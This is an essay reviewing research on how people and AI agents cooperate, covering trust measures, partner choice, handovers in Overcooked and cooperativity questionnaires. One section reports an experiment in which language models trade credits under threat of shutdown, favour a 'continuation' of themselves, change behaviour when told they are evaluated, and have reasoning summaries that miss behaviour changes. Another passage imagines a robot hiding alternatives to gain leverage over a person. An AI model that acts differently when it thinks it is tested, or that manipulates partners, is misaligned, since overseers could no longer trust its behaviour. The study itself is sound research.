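In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review research on how people and machines affect each other's behaviour. They call the general tendency to cooperate less with machines the "machine penalty". They describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots got more cooperation from their partners than humans did, but this advantage disappeared when players learned that they were facing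 a bot.

Indifference to the bot's points may not fully explain this, because in a repeated game even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate with a partner that responds to her moves. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat and starts by cooperating. In the running example, a player who always cooperates gets 3 points a round. If she defects once and then returns to cooperating, she gets 5 points, then 0, then 3 a round again. Always cooperating earns her more if the chance of another round is above two thirds. A player who still defects may doubt that a machine will respond to her, or may not have worked out what defecting will lead to.

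An agent can therefore protect itself by making its cooperation depend on its partner's. If it always cooperates, a partner who doesn't care about its score can easily exploit it, however highly the agent values the partner's score. Penalties could also protect the agent. In a single round of the running game, a fine of more than 2 points for defecting makes cooperation the better choice even for a player who cares only about her own points. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took to be machines.

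### Trusting a machine without caring about it

People can trust a machine without caring whether it gains anything, because trust puts their own outcomes at risk. Razin and Feigh use a trust index, adapted from the psychologist Gottman, that makes this explicit:

trust index = 1/2 + own control / (2 × partner control)

Both kinds of control are calculated only from the outcomes of the person deciding whether to trust, so the machine's outcomes do not appear in the formula. In the self-driving car example, the driver gets 50 if she trusts the car and it works, and −100 if she trusts it and it fails. If she drives herself, she gets −50 when the car would have worked, because she regrets her choice, and 30 when it would have failed. Trusting gives her −25 on average and driving herself gives her −10, so her own control is the difference, −15. A working car gives her 0 on average and a failing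 one −35, so partner control is 35. The index is 1/2 − 15/70, or about 0.29. Razin and Feigh interpret values below 0.5 as trust that a reluctant person gives because of incentives, and higher values as trust freely given.

One study tested interdependence measures on 60 people, each of whom read eight scenarios with outcome tables. Half the scenarios involved trusting a person, such as a friend who suggests a route, and half involved trusting a machine, such as a satellite navigation system. Statistical models based on these measures fitted people's decisions roughly equally well in both cases.

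One model matched 100 per cent of the decisions, but this fit is less impressive than it appears. The model used a method that compares each case with the most similar ones on record, and such a method can score perfectly on old cases by matching each one to itself. Errors were much higher when the models had to predict new decisions.

The trustee's own control, or how much it stood to gain by being trustworthy, was among the best predictors of trust. A person can use this to predict what a machine will do without wanting the machine to have the gain. The tables also listed what each machine would gain or lose, so participants didn't have to decide for themselves whether a machine can gain anything.

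Razin and Feigh acknowledge a rival account, in which people trust strangers partly out of respect, to avoid casting doubt on their character. If that account is right, trust in robots would need a separate theory. Based on their results, they favour one theory for trust in both people and robots.

### Choosing a machine as a partner

In McKee and colleagues' third study, people were more willing to play Coins again with agents that seemed warm, but perceived competence had no significant effect. In the first two studies, 200 people played with four agents and compared them in pairs. Two agents had an orientation of 0° and two had 45°. One of each kind replaced half its moves with random ones, which made it seem less competent.

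People tended to prefer the agent that seemed warmer. Each step of difference in perceived warmth multiplied the odds of preferring the warmer agent by 2.2 in the first study and 2.6 in the second. People also tended to prefer the agent that seemed less competent, as each step in perceived competence multiplied the odds by about 0.8. In the first study, perceived warmth and competence together accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in preferences, compared with 36 per cent for the player's score. In the second, the figures were 50 and 21 per cent.

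The rules may explain the preference for less competent agents. A skilful selfish agent takes more of the player's coins, and in the first study the player lost 2 points for each one taken. Participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one.

But the second study weakens this explanation. McKee and colleagues added 2 points to every reward, so the player now gained 2 points whenever a considerate agent collected a coin of its own colour, and no longer lost points when a selfish agent took the player's coins. This should have made skill matter more, yet people still tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent. McKee and colleagues did not expect this result and leave its cause open.

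Some players felt guilty about taking the considerate agents' coins, which is better evidence that people care what the agents gain than a preference for warm agents is. Warmth is a judgement of how well another's aims fit one's own, so even a selfish player has good reason to prefer a partner who leaves her coins alone.

McKee and colleagues point out that this guilt conflicts with Karpus and colleagues' finding. Both results could be true, however, because McKee and colleagues' participants had no human partner for comparison. They may have felt some guilt towards the agents, but less than they would have towards a person.

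### Social rules and the owner behind the machine

Evidence that people treat machines socially goes back to at least the 1990s, when Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people are polite to computers and return their favours, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. The researchers called this approach "Computers Are Social Actors". Zhou and colleagues cite a study of a ball-tossing game in which participants made up for the exclusion of an artificial player, as people do for an excluded person, though to a lesser extent. This suggests that people give a machine's outcomes some weight, but less than they give a person's.

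People can also cooperate with a machine because they follow a social rule, without any concern for the machine. Someone who returns favours out of habit will cooperate with a machine that has just cooperated with her, even if she thinks nobody gains from its points. An experimenter could distinguish this habit from concern by letting her give up 1 point so that the machine gains 2, before it has done anything for her. She would have a reason to do so if she put a weight above 1/2 on the machine's outcomes, but not if she were only returning favours. Likewise, the players who responded to Ethan's smiles and regret in de Melo and colleagues' experiments may have been predicting his next move without caring how he felt.

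Other people may think of those behind the machine rather than the machine itself. Razin and Feigh describe trust in a robot as extending to the company that sells it, the engineers who designed it and the laws that regulate it. Concern could extend in the same way. For example, someone who blocks a delivery robot may think of the courier firm or the customer waiting for dinner.

A direct test would keep the machine's behaviour and points the same and change only who receives the money. If people cooperate more when a named person receives the money than when nobody does, they are taking account of who gains. If they cooperate equally, a social rule is the more likely explanation. Designers could increase cooperation by telling people who benefits from a robot's work if people take account of who gains, but this would make little difference if they are following a social rule.

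### What AI models cooperate for

When both parties are AI models, it is unclear what either gains. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, ask how to find out why models cooperate. Their question follows recent security incidents, including one involving OpenAI models and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which some agents appeared to help the group by giving up their own chance of completing a task. Those agents might have valued the group's success for its own sake or helped only because they shared a goal. If an agent's rewards conflict with those of a copy of itself, it should keep helping the copy if it values the group, but stop if it was helping because of a shared goal.

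Perrault and Wilder propose four kinds of experiment to separate regard for others from instrumental cooperation, which is cooperation as a means to something else:

- **Change who will find out.** If a model cooperates more when future partners will learn what it did, reputation is one of its reasons.
- **Change the benefit.** Helping a partner get a task it likes is better evidence of regard than giving it money, which the partner could later use to return the favour.
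- **Change the partner's description but not its usefulness.** If the model's behaviour changes, regard for the partner probably plays a part.
- **Change the partner's usefulness.** If the model's behaviour stays the same, instrumental reasons probably play little part, unless a change in regard happens to cancel them out.

They tried these methods on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in an imaginary environment where each model had to earn credits. At the end of every round, each model paid 10 credits for its computing, and any model whose balance fell below 0 was shut down. In one example, a model had 9 credits and its partner had 20. The model could earn 1 credit while its partner earned nothing, which would leave the model with 0 after paying for its computing and keep it running. Or it could earn nothing while its partner earned 100, which would leave the model with −1 and end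 its run.

GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 extra credits to a partner described as its "continuation". It almost never did so for a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical and said that the partner had a copy of everything in the model's context. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence of regard for others that depends on how close they seem. Reputation also mattered, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to its partners' credits when future partners would learn of its choices. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

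Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as much as its own and usually accepted shutdown to keep a partner running. The main exception was a partner that tended to spend spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let the environment shut that partner down. Making Fable's choices public changed them little, which suggests that its cooperation was mostly not instrumental. Some of the evidence is thin. In one condition, Fable refused to answer 43 of 48 requests, leaving only five choices to analyse.

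The result for the "continuation" could also reflect self-interest, if the model regards its continuation as itself. Interdependence theory assumes two parties with separate outcomes, and Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that models may not clearly distinguish themselves from others. If a model doesn't, the experiment can't establish whether it is being generous or looking after its own future.

It is also uncertain whether the credits motivate the models at all. Perrault and Wilder accept that nobody knows what models want, and that experimenters can't pay them as they pay people. The models consistently chose more credits over fewer, but gave up some credits for tasks they preferred. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, favoured routine data labelling over tutoring. These choices show that the credits influence the models' behaviour, but a model could make the same choices if it was playing along with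 the story or trying to do well on what it took to be a test.

The framing made a large difference, as it did when language models answered the slider measure. In another condition, Perrault and Wilder told the models that their evaluation would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits per model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative, while Fable began to favour copies of itself over other partners.

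The models' written reasoning is only a partial check on these interpretations. GLM 5.3 usually mentioned reputation when publicity changed its behaviour, but the summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning barely reflected several changes in its behaviour. GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19 per cent of its ordinary responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. The lack of such a reference is weak evidence that a model took the situation to be real, because even GLM 5.3 mentioned a test less than half the time when it had been told it was in one.

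Perrault and Wilder therefore offer their results mainly as a demonstration of method. They expect developers to train future agents to have more lasting dispositions, because an agent that works alongside others for months would be less useful if its attitude to them changed with every instruction. Such experiments could then predict more about a model's behaviour elsewhere. Until then, a designer who enters a model's credits in an outcome matrix is recording what it responds to in one setting, and it may pursue something different in another.

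## What an outcome matrix leaves out of working together

An agent could have a fully accurate outcome matrix and still not know whether its partner will come back tomorrow, or which of them should carry the onions to the pot. Interdependence theorists have written a lot about why people stay or leave, but the designers who borrowed the matrix mostly did not use that part of the theory. The theory covers how partners divide tasks in much less depth, so designers have turned to other accounts of joint work.

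### Satisfied partners who leave

Griffin defines a person's comparison level as the threshold above which an outcome seems attractive to her. It depends on what she has come to expect, and it determines whether she is satisfied. Thibaut and Kelley added a separate standard, the comparison level for alternatives, which depends on the best outcome she could get elsewhere and determines whether she stays.

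Suppose a person gets 3 a day from hunting hares alongside an agent:

| She expects | Her best alternative | Satisfied? | Stays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4 | yes | no |
| 5 | 1 | no | yes |
| 5 | 4 | no | no |

Her outcome is 3 in every row. In the second row she enjoys working with the agent but leaves because she can get 1 more elsewhere. In the third she is unhappy but stays because she has nowhere better to go, so an agent would be wrong to take her staying as a sign of satisfaction.

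Wagner and Arkin's robot would miss these differences, because it calculates the same dependence for a partner with a better offer as for one with no other offer.

An agent that maximises the sum of its own and its partner's outcomes can drive her away. Suppose it can divide the work so that it gets 7 a day and she gets 3, or it gets 4 and she gets 5. The totals are 10 and 9, so it chooses the first division. If she has an alternative worth 4 a day, she leaves after the first day, and the agent then catches hares alone for 3 a day. After four days it has 7 + 3 × 3 = 16, the same as the second division would have given it, and from the fifth day it has less.

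Commitment is a person's intention to keep a relationship going. In the psychologist Caryl Rusbult's investment model, commitment rises with satisfaction and investment, and falls as the alternatives improve. Rusbult (1983) defines satisfaction as rewards minus costs, minus the comparison level. Investment is whatever a person has put into the relationship and would lose by leaving. The woman in the second row of the table gains 1 a day by moving. If teaching a new partner how she works takes effort worth 20, she benefits from the move only after 20 days.

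A calculating person would count only the future effort, since she can't recover the effort she spent on the old partner whether she stays or leaves. People do not always calculate like this. *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga) traces the investment model to attempts to understand persistence that seems irrational.

In a role-playing experiment by Rusbult (1980), commitment increased with investment and decreased with the value of the alternatives. *Willingness to Sacrifice in Close Relationships* (Van Lange, Rusbult and colleagues, 1997) reports six studies in which people were more willing to make sacrifices when they were strongly committed and had poor alternatives. Most of the studies were surveys, so some people may have felt committed because they had already sacrificed a lot. But if commitment does influence sacrifice, the weight a person gives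 to a partner's outcomes depends partly on the partnership. An agent's estimate of that weight could then become outdated when its partner receives a better offer elsewhere, even if nothing in their shared matrix has changed.

### Later rounds and missing information

A single matrix describes one choice, whereas the *Atlas* also considers which situation each choice leads to. Suppose two hunters share a stag every day, worth 5 to each. If they spent one day digging a pit instead, they would eat nothing that day, but every later stag would be worth 8 to each. A matrix for the first day contains only the 5 and the 0, so digging looks worse. Over three days, however, digging on the first day gives each hunter 0 + 8 + 8 = 16, while hunting every day gives 15. McKee and colleagues' agents learned to look ahead in this way when they left the last apple in a patch, but they did so through long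 experience of the game and had no matrix.

Information is incomplete when a party does not know some of the outcomes, or does not know what the other party knows. If a designer replaces an unknown outcome with its average, the agent can mispredict what its partner will do. Suppose a hare is worth either 3 or 6 to the partner, with equal probability, and she is sure that the agent will hunt stag. The average is 4.5, which is less than her 5 for a shared stag, so the agent predicts that she will hunt stag. But there is an even chance that a hare is worth 6 to her, in which case she will hunt hare. The Bayesian agents in earlier examples avoid this mistake by giving each possibility its own probability.

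### Needing someone for a task

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues developed a theory of dependence that starts from goals instead of payoffs. In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, Falcone and Castelfranchi say that one agent depends on another for a task if the first lacks the power to achieve its goal and the second has that power. Power here means having the necessary actions, skills and resources, with a high enough chance of success.

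They distinguish two ways a pair can need each other. In reciprocal dependence, each needs the other for a different goal. For example, a firefighter needs a robot to lift a beam, and the robot needs her to unlock a door. In mutual dependence, both have the same goal, such as freeing a victim. Both cases could have the same outcome matrix, with 5 for each party if both help and nothing otherwise. But once the robot in the first case is through its door, it has no further reason to lift the firefighter's beam, while a robot that wants to free the victim defeats its own goal if it doesn't help her.

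The chance of getting help also depends on how many possible helpers there are and whether a person needs one or all of them. If any one of three robots could lift the beam, and each is free 80 per cent of the time regardless of the others, the firefighter gets help with a probability of 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. If she needs all three, the probability is 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these OR-dependence and AND-dependence. OR-dependence gives a person alternatives, so the theory helps to explain where her comparison level for alternatives comes from.

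People act on how much they believe they depend on a partner, and they may be mistaken. A firefighter who overestimates her own strength, or underestimates the robot's, will not ask for help she needs. A robot could also exploit her beliefs by concealing that another robot is available to help, which would strengthen its bargaining position.

The basic definition is incomplete too, because it does not include how much a goal matters. The firefighter depends on the robot in the same sense whether the robot is holding up a roof or holding a door. An outcome matrix does include how much a goal matters, so a designer could reasonably use both.

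### Supporting a partner

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues apply a similar idea to robot design. Designers usually ask how much a robot can do by itself and how much it may do without outside control. Johnson and colleagues also ask how well it can support others who depend on it and cope with its own dependence on them. In their view, a robot needs to be aware of this interdependence, take it into account when acting, and have the abilities to support it.

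These abilities have to match the partner's. If a person needs to know how the robot is progressing, the robot must be able to tell her. If she can help it find its way, its navigation program must accept her guidance.

A dependency is hard if the task cannot go ahead without it, and soft if it helps but is not required. A robot entering a room with one door has a hard dependency on that door, and a robot with two doors to choose from has a soft dependency on each. Soft dependencies include information such as "I'm running late". Someone waiting for a lift has a monitoring dependency, because they have to watch its doors or wait for a bell.

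Johnson and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people, in teams of two to eight, collected coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. Players could see only the room they were in, but they could talk to each other. About 60 per cent of their communication consisted of reports on their progress or on where blocks were, and this share grew as the required order became more complex. The teams could have finished without these reports, but the reports save work. A player searching nine rooms for the only red block opens five rooms on average, while a player who has been told where it is opens one. The study was very small and involved no robots, so it leaves open how much a robot's reports would help human teams.

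Joint activity theory, which builds on the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation, describes the coordination itself. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of Alan and Barbara, who sit down to play a piano duet. They have to choose the same Mozart duet, then match each other's entrances, tempo and volume. To do this they rely on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that both have and each thinks the other has. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) argues that common ground makes partners interpredictable, meaning that each can anticipate what the other will do. An agent with a theory of mind predicts the person it works with, but it must also behave so that the person can predict it.

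Partners also need directability, the ability to redirect each other as conditions change. Wagner and Arkin's rescue robot lacked this ability. When the robot set off for the hazards while the human headed for the victims, the human could not call it over, because none of the robot's six steps allowed for such a request.

### Counting handovers in a kitchen

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measures how much partners in the cooking game *Overcooked* rely on each other. It describes each action by the conditions it requires and the conditions it makes true or false. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first makes true a condition that the second requires. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up.

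An interdependence is constructive if the object ends up as part of the goal, as when an onion goes into a soup, and the handover is not a loop. A handover is a loop if the giver gets the object back in the same state, or if the receiver has already held it in that state. Two cooks passing the same onion back and forth therefore does not count as constructive.

The four agents tested were COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. Developers had trained each one mainly to earn the reward for serving soup, using a varied population of simulated partners so that it could cooperate with strangers. In one of the two test kitchens, a counter separated the players and neither could make soup alone. In the other, either player could do every task.

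Biswas and colleagues first paired the agents with a scripted partner in the kitchen where passing was optional. The partner kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. COLE ignored 89 per cent of these offers, MEP ignored 76 per cent, and the other two ignored all of them. Runs with COLE averaged 0.6 constructive handovers, but would have averaged 4.4 if both players had followed the plan.

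They then paired the agents with models that had learned to play like people, and with 36 students, five of them in a pilot. The table shows the average reward and the average number of constructive handovers:

| Agent and partner | Reward, passing optional | Handovers | Reward, passing required | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COLE, human model** | 100 | 7.5 | 200 | 35.0 |
| **MEP, human model** | 140 | 1.1 | 180 | 29.5 |
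| **HSP, human model** | 160 | 4.5 | 180 | 30.0 |
| **FCP, human model** | 100 | 6.0 | 120 | 24.0 |
| **COLE, people** | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| **MEP, people** | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| **HSP, people** | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| **FCP, people** | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

Where passing was optional, agents could earn a high reward while hardly relying on their partners. MEP earned a reward of 140 with a human model as its partner and made about one handover. (Biswas and colleagues report identical handover figures for MEP when it played with a copy of itself, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.) Reward and constructive handovers had a correlation of 0.19 where passing was optional and 0.81 where it was required. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward alone is a poor measure of cooperation when players can do the task on their own.

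The high correlation has limited value as evidence. Every soup in the divided kitchen needs the same items passed across the counter, so teams that serve more soup must make more handovers. When the agents play with people in that kitchen, the average number of handovers is within 2 per cent of one fifth of the reward for all four agents. Counting handovers there therefore adds almost no information beyond the reward, and the measure's usefulness depends on what it adds in the kitchen where passing is optional.

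In that kitchen, the agents missed between 70 and 98 per cent of the handovers that people started. But the measure counts any onion put on the counter as the start of a handover, even if the person only wanted to free her hands. Even in the divided kitchen, the agents missed about two fifths of the handovers, so some of those missed in the other kitchen were probably not offers.

### Cooking alone

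If either cook can make soup alone, an agent that ignores its partner's onions may be doing nothing wrong. Suppose two cooks serve four soups if each works alone, six if they pass ingredients, and only two if one tries to pass and the other ignores it. If the partner joins in with probability p, trying to pass yields 6p + 2(1 − p) soups on average, which is better than 4 only if p is above 0.5. This is a stag hunt, and an agent that doubts its partner will join in should cook alone. Working separately also means that one cook can still make soup if the other leaves.

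Low reliance is a failure if passing would have produced more soup and the partner was ready to take part, as the scripted partner was. Biswas and colleagues report how many handovers full cooperation would have produced in that test, but not how much reward, so it is unclear how much reward the agents lost. HSP and FCP earned no reward with this partner, so the problem was already visible in their ordinary scores.

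Preliminary training experiments partly support both sides. Biswas and colleagues trained three of the algorithms on the task reward plus 0.3 times a reward for constructive handovers. The agents learned to make more handovers, but their task reward stayed about the same, so the added cooperation did little harm to the task but produced no more soup. An agent trained this way could even learn to pass an onion that it might as well have cooked itself, because a single needless handover still counts as constructive.

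The best argument for penalising low reliance is its effect on people. A person who prepares onions for a partner that never takes them has wasted her work and may stop offering them. Biswas and colleagues cite research suggesting that unreturned cooperation damages trust, but they did not report asking their participants how the ignored onions made them feel.

### Asking the partner

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale is based on joint activity theory and covers a single interaction. Its 14 statements concern traits of a good partner, such as making its intentions clear, knowing its limits and accepting direction. One statement is "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the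 sense of being a team, with three each on the team, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution. People rate every statement on both scales from 1 to 6.

The researchers tested the scales on 409 people in three settings. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. Each student played with another person, a program whose rules came from human play, and a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. In the second, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, some of which worked against the person's goal or failed to help. In the third, 133 electric car drivers rated a route planner on the first scale only, because the planner has too little agency to seem like a teammate.

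The average ratings in Hanabi were:

| Partner | Cooperativity | Team | Own contribution | Partner's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| **Rule-based program** | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| **Learning program** | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The order matched the researchers' prediction. The large gap between the two programs is better evidence for the scales than the small gap between the person and the rule-based program. Participants learned whether their partner was human just before they filled in the questionnaires, so some may have rated the person higher for being human.

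Answers to the cooperativity statements were highly consistent, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 (the maximum is 1). Answers to the statements about one's own contribution were less consistent, with an average of 0.55, and people gave themselves almost the same ratings whoever they played with. They may like to think of themselves as cooperative, or the game may have given them little chance to be uncooperative.

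Cooperativity ratings also correlated at 0.74 on average with ratings of the partner's competence, so the scale may partly measure whether the partner seems good at the task. Attig and colleagues have not yet shown that higher ratings go with better joint performance. Giving the scales to cooks in Biswas and colleagues' kitchen would be a useful test of whether people notice the handovers that an agent ignores, and whether they mind.

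### A bigger matrix

A defender of the outcome matrix could reply that the 2 × 2 table is only the smallest example of one. A designer can add "leave" as an action whose outcome is the partner's best alternative, add messages and handovers as actions, and replace single actions with plans covering several rounds.

Grossi and Turrini (2011), in *Dependence in games and dependence games*, show that dependence theory can be restated in game theory. In their definition, one player depends on another for an outcome if the other's action in that outcome is the best one for the first player. In the running prisoner's dilemma, each party depends on the other for mutual cooperation, because a partner's cooperation gives a cooperator 3 instead of 0. Neither depends on the other for mutual defection, because a partner's defection gives a defector 1 instead of 5. The definition therefore picks out mutual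 cooperation, which both parties prefer to the equilibrium of mutual defection.

An outcome matrix grows quickly as parties, actions or rounds are added. With n parties and k actions each, it contains n × kⁿ numbers, which is 8 for two parties with two actions and 1,215 for five parties with three. Adding rounds makes it grow even faster. When two parties have two actions each, a plan for two rounds specifies a first action and a response to each of the partner's two possible actions. That gives each party 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans, and the matrix 64 cells. Three rounds require 16,384 cells, and four require more than a billion.

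A designer can avoid writing all this out by describing what each action requires and changes, as Biswas and colleagues do for their kitchen, and letting a program calculate the results. But that description already specifies who must hand what to whom, so the designer has adopted a task-based account and is using the matrix only to summarise its consequences.

The partner's numbers are harder to get because the agent has to learn them. If it learned one cell per encounter and met her ten times a day, the three-round matrix would take about four and a half years. It could learn faster by assuming that a few preferences explain all her outcomes, but the accuracy of its estimates would depend on that assumption. Some of the numbers hardly show in her behaviour. The agent may discover what her alternative is worth only when she leaves. Her comparison level lowers her satisfaction with every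 cell equally, so it doesn't change her choices within the matrix. The agent would have to ask her about it.

Even a complete matrix can leave the partners without a decision. Suppose Alan and Barbara know ten duets, and each duet is worth 5 to both of them if they choose the same one. Their matrix has 100 cells and ten equally good solutions. They choose by remembering which duet they practised last week. A designer could give that duet a slightly higher outcome, but would have to know about the practice, and the number would be wrong for pianists who had practised a different one.
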